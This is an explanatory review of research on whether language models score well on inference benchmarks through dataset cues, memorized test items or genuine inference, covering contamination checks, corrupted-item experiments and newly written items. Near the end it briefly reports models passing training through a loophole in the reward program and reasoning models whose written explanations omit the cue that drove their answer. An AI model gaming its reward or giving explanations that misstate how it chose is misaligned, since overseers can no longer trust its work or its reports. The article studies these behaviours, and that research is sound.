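Human checking is the slowest remedy. Qiu and colleagues began with 250 candidate passages, and two checkers found that about 11% were not valid examples of insufficient evidence, some because they did settle the claim. After the researchers removed these and the easy ones, and set aside the claims used in training, they had 54 left for testing. That is enough to detect a fall from 96% to 1%, but not to rank two good systems. Replacing the answer options with free answers would not have removed the cue, because it was in the passage.

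## Cue or memory: inference tests repeated on large language models, 2020 to 2026

When a language model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the test items from an old public benchmark like MultiNLI. If the model does well on that benchmark, it may have used a cue, remembered the items, or made the inferences they were meant to test. These explanations predict different results when researchers damage the items or write new ones.

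| Explanation | When researchers remove words from the items | When they write new items |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The score holds up until the cue goes | The score holds up if the new writers have the old habits |
| Memorized item | The score holds up best on items from the training data | The score drops |
| Intended inference | The score drops once the necessary words go | The score holds up, even without cues |

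A model can also combine them, remembering some items and using cues on others.

### Winograd sentences in GPT-3's training data

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI tried to delete test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers instead flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the unflagged items.

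"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), the GPT-3 paper, flagged 45% of the Winograd items as possibly present in the training text and confirmed that 132 schemas were there, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the unflagged items, but a drop this small need not come from memorization. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged items, and a model 25 times smaller, which could memorize far less, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the flagged PIQA items were easier.

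A test item can match text in the training data without its answer appearing there. On three reading tests, the researchers flagged more than 90% of the items as matches, but in every match they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and its answer.

A Winograd sentence copied into the training text can be unhelpful to a model because the copy is as ambiguous as the test item. An example is "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy," where "he" could refer to either person. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences resembling the test items. BERT scored 79.2% on the 53 original schemas with a match and 69.5% on the other 220. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, but both models did better on matched items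 in all three datasets. On the original schemas, the advantage disappeared for the closest matches, which were nearly all exact copies. A similar sentence without the ambiguity, such as one about someone who can't lift a heavy box, may teach a model more than a copy of the question does.

### Accuracy without nouns or word order

Other researchers left the training data unchanged and removed words from the test items. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed every word of a given class, such as all the nouns. BERT still correctly labeled one MultiNLI pair a contradiction after its premise was reduced to "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis to "Every single is a".

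BERT, trained on ordinary MultiNLI, scored 83.7% on intact items and 69.8% on items without nouns, so it kept 72% of its accuracy above chance. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model, RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 43.7% and kept only 26%. The researchers concluded that MultiNLI has more cues and that Adversarial NLI is the better test.

The example above shows a weakness in this reasoning. "Not all are" conflicts with "every single is" whatever the missing nouns were, so a reader could validly infer the right answer from the fragments. A model may also guess some of the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, found that RoBERTa could restore a missing noun 14.7% of the time in sentences that had lost all their nouns, compared with 34.1% in otherwise intact ones.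 They also repeated the experiment on seven other language tasks. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%, which is unsurprising because words like "awful" convey the verdict without any nouns.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words of each sentence 100 times, so that no word kept its place. RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MultiNLI items, but random guessing would also be right at least once in 100 tries on practically every item. For items it got right when intact, RoBERTa also got 71% of the shuffled versions right, which is a more useful figure.

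Two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled items. The comparison with RoBERTa is unfair to them, because the researchers had picked only shuffled items that RoBERTa labeled correctly.

RoBERTa could detect word order. When the researchers also trained it to be uncertain about shuffled sentences, the share of items with at least one shuffled version that it labeled correctly fell from 98% to 33%, about what it would get by giving every shuffled item the same label, while its accuracy on intact items did not fall. Ordinary training on MultiNLI had apparently done little to make it use word order.

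### The same damage, eight language models

All these models had been trained on NLI examples, so they could have learned the cues from them. Large language models usually answer without such training, but they may have seen the test. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments on eight of them in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They ran four open models themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. They used a hosting service for the other four: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Only Grok reasoned before answering.

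The researchers damaged the items in 19 ways. They removed one or two classes of words, kept only certain classes, shuffled words singly or in short runs, removed the premise, or swapped the two sentences. Without nouns, for example, the SNLI hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would become "A is not taking for any of her". With only nouns and verbs, it would become "woman is taking money sticks", which loses the negation.

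Damaged items often pushed a model toward one answer. Muse Glimmer gave 96% of the MultiNLI items the same label once the nouns were gone. A model like this may still find "contradiction" relatively more likely on the right items, without ever ranking it first. The researchers therefore corrected the scores that a model gives to the possible answers:

centered score = score for an answer on this item − average score for that answer over all items

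Suppose a model gives "neutral" a score of 8 and "contradiction" a score of 6 on one item, but averages 9 and 4 over all the damaged items (the numbers are invented). Subtracting the averages gives centered scores of −1 and 2, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The correction doesn't use the correct answers. It raised DeepSeek's retained share on MultiNLI with the nouns removed from 22% to 49%.

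The table gives accuracy on intact items and the retained share without nouns. The Adversarial NLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| System | MultiNLI, intact | Retained without nouns | Adversarial NLI, intact | Retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
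| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly retained 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. The fine-tuned RoBERTa showed the same contrast as the language models, and the larger OLMo retained hardly more than the smaller one. This suggests the contrast comes more from the datasets than from the models. With all the words shuffled, the four open models showed a similar contrast, retaining 32% to 52% on MultiNLI and 2% to 18% on Adversarial NLI.

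Adversarial NLI differs from MultiNLI in other ways, such as its longer premises, so a third dataset, RTE, is a useful comparison. RTE is older and was not designed to fool neural networks, but a simple hypothesis-only classifier does worse than chance on it. When the nouns were removed, each language model retained less on RTE (17% to 48%) than on MultiNLI.

Grok is the exception, with 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI. But the researchers gave it only 400 items per test, so the 43% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The scores needed for the correction are also unavailable for Grok and Mistral, so their shares are probably too low.

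The intact scores are close to the best current results on these tests. The best language models reach about 89% on MultiNLI without any training on it, roughly what RoBERTa reached with training in 2019. Scores may not be able to rise much further. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B had disagreed with the official label, and found some ambiguity in every one. One premise says that you could annex Cuba but that "they" wouldn't like it, and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but Llama answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people. Disputed labels may also help explain why Grok scored lower on MultiNLI than on the supposedly harder test.

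### Looking for the test in the training data

MultiNLI has been on the web since 2017, so memorization is a natural explanation for why models still score well when its examples are damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of contamination in three ways.

The researchers first hid one word of an item and asked Qwen to fill it in, which a model that has memorized the item should do well. Qwen's success rate was 56% on MultiNLI, mostly because the hidden word also appeared in the item's other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate was 29% on MultiNLI and between 27% and 34% on the rounds of Adversarial NLI.

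The second check, Min-K%++, looks at the words in an item to which a model assigns the lowest probability. Text from the model's training data should contain fewer very unlikely words. For OLMo, the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI showed the strongest signs of having been seen in training. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so this result may reflect training on the Wikipedia articles rather than on the test.

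Finally, they searched for runs of 13 words in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. They found matches for 21% of MultiNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% for the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. They found matches for at most 4% of long hypotheses, which were written for the test. Performance on Adversarial NLI, whose premises appeared more often in the training data, also fell more when the nouns were removed.

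Within each dataset, a familiar premise made no clear difference. The researchers compared the items whose premises they had found against the remaining items, across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, where about 4 would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

This is good evidence that having read the premise doesn't protect a model from damage. It is weaker evidence about memorized items, because a model can't learn the label from a premise in Wikipedia or a novel. The exact search found too few hypotheses for a comparison, and it misses reworded or reformatted copies. Madaan and colleagues had the same difficulty with premises. They trained two Llama-style models from scratch, searched the training text for runs of eight words, and found virtually no gain from overlap on the NLI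 tests.

### Removing the words that carry the cues

To test the rival explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier, which labeled 54.3% of MultiNLI correctly. They called the items it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", as in the 2018 studies. If cues protect a model from damage, its accuracy should fall less on the easy items than on the hard ones.

In the three models that had retained the most, easy items lost less than hard ones. For the larger OLMo, the difference was 7.5 points when nouns were removed, 10.2 when words were shuffled, and 18.1 when the premise was removed. But when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones across the three models. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes function words such as "no" and "not", the best-known cues to contradiction in MultiNLI.

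The full results contain another sign of this. When only nouns and verbs were left in the text, restoring the adverbs raised the open models' retained share by 19 to 24 points on MultiNLI but by at most 5 on Adversarial NLI. Standard tagging programs count "not" and "never" as adverbs. Restoring the adjectives instead raised the share by 16 to 19 points on MultiNLI and by 5 to 15 on Adversarial NLI.

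The reversal is evidence against memory, since a model that recognized an item should not depend so much on these particular words. It does less to distinguish cues from inference, because deleting "not" from a contradiction removes a cue but also changes the sentence's meaning. A model that understood the sentence would change its answer too.

The other five models don't fit the pattern well. For Muse Glimmer, easy items lost less under only two kinds of damage. For GPT-4o, easy items lost 9.2 points more without nouns, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed a reliable difference only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok showed none. The researchers can't rule out that the hosted models had memorized parts of MultiNLI or used cues the classifier didn't detect.

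### 368 items that no model had seen

Using new test items avoids the problem of searching training data for old ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and dropped any with a 13-word match in OLMo's training data. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. They followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples for the first, and were instructed to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for the second.

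Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept 168 items in MultiNLI's style, 148 cue-free items, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses correctly labeled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items but only 41.9% of the cue-free ones. The imitation therefore had stronger cues than MultiNLI itself, much as GPT-4's imitation of SNLI had stronger cues than SNLI.

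In each cell of the table, the first figure is for items in MultiNLI's style and the second for cue-free items.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Retained without nouns | Retained with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 / 97% | 72 / 47% | 49 / 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99 / 98% | 75 / 57% | 50 / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98 / 95% | 73 / 54% | 59 / 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 99 / 98% | 54 / 45% | 50 / 68% |
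| GPT-4o | 98 / 95% | 60 / 51% | 56 / 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 / 97% | 53 / 49% | 46 / 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98 / 93% | 52 / 37% | 42 / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 98 / 94% | 50 / 42% | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the MultiNLI-style items, and about as much as they had on MultiNLI. Memory can't explain this, because the items were new. With only nouns and verbs, the order reversed for all seven models tested. Among the MultiNLI-style items, the models lost 11 to 28 points less without nouns on those the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models and Grok can evidently use these cues too, although the effect didn't appear for them on MultiNLI.

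Some of the gaps are small, and with about 150 items of each kind, a gap of less than about 15 points could be chance for any one model. The eight models all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues.

The models scored 93% to 98% on intact cue-free items, so they can make this kind of inference when the known cues are missing and the item is new. Their high scores on MultiNLI therefore don't mean that they can only use shortcuts. But a model using only cues could also get many MultiNLI items right, so the benchmark can't show which method a model used on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say that understanding the sentences is sufficient for a high score on MultiNLI, but that much of this understanding isn't necessary.

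The new items were easy, though. Most were labeled by only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and they spent a median of 21 seconds on each item. The researchers kept an item only if the volunteers agreed with the intended answer and nobody had flagged a problem, which removed the ambiguous cases that make up many of the errors on MultiNLI. A model that scores 95% on these items might not do as well on difficult inferences.

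Research on models' inner workings also suggests that an ability and a shortcut can coexist. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", along with the same prompts without the negation. The models preferred the right answer for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the plain ones. Adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make them prefer the right answer.

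The cause seemed to lie in the later layers, where some components promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", with or without "not" in the prompt. Switching off these components raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. The researchers reported the best result from all the layers they tried, which somewhat overstates the improvement, but the models clearly contained information about the negation that their answers did not reflect.

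### When the model already knows the answer

A model can also answer correctly because it has learned the fact in question, without having seen the item or used a cue in its wording. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, replaced the verb phrases of premises with random ones. One item paired the altered premise that George Bush resided in Texas with the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The hypothesis may be true, but it doesn't follow from the premise. Three large models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they classified the hypothesis as true on its own.

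Large language models show what looks like a hypothesis-only shortcut on inference tests. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to facts learned in pre-training, whereas the hypothesis-only baseline of 2018 relied on artifacts in the dataset. Balancing a dataset's words would therefore not remove this shortcut.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separated the two sources using 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with evidence passages. They damaged only the evidence. A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer, so the wording revealed little about the answers.

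On BioASQ, five language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence. On MultiNLI, the same models retained 26% to 51% without the premise. Both ranges use AUC instead of accuracy because the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor. With only the nouns and verbs of the evidence or premise, the models retained 83% to 96% on BioASQ and 38% to 47% on MultiNLI. Removing the other words did little harm on BioASQ, presumably because the models already knew much of the biology.

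So a high score on damaged items can come from knowledge as well as cues. This is as much of a problem as an artifact when the test is meant to measure whether a model can read the evidence, though it would be fine in a test of medical knowledge. The problem will get worse as models learn more.

### Do reasoning models escape shortcuts?

Grok's results hint that models that reason before answering might depend less on the dataset's cues, but results from one model on 400 items per test aren't enough to establish this. Like the models that answered directly, Grok lost less on new items with helpful cues. Most of the other evidence comes from different tasks.

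*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on multiple-choice items with and without the question. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models were given the complete item, but in only 15 of 36 when they were given just the options. Longer reasoning helped only slightly with the options alone. Reasoning therefore seems to help more with answering the question than with guessing from the options, though GPT-5 still got 55.7% of grade-school science items right from the options alone, where chance is about 25%.

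In one case, a model's written reasoning showed that it picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. This trick failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. The hidden question was about a reaction that gives off heat. More often, models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the question. On the science test, when a model guessed at the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Crude tricks were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

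This depends on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, including planting obvious cues that then appeared in the models' reasoning, but they treat the reasoning only as soft evidence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gives more cause for doubt. In one experiment, a black square marked the right answer in several easy examples and then marked a possibly wrong option in the real question. When reasoning models switched to the marked option, the square appeared in their explanations only 17% to 35% of the time. For the best model without built-in reasoning, the figure was 3%.

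A more direct test is to remove the cue and see whether the answer stays the same. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as reasoning that gives the right answer with a hint in the prompt and the wrong answer without it. In training, the definition also covers answers that pass only because of a loophole in the program that rewards the model, however sensible the reasoning looks.

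Training can teach a reasoning model shortcuts, just as it taught BERT. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a theory-of-mind dataset that contained shortcuts. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and believe. The researchers used both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with and without written reasoning. With every method, the models became more accurate on questions from the same dataset but failed on harder questions about what one person thinks another believes. A language model judge also rated their written reasoning below that of models prompted to think step by step without training on the task.
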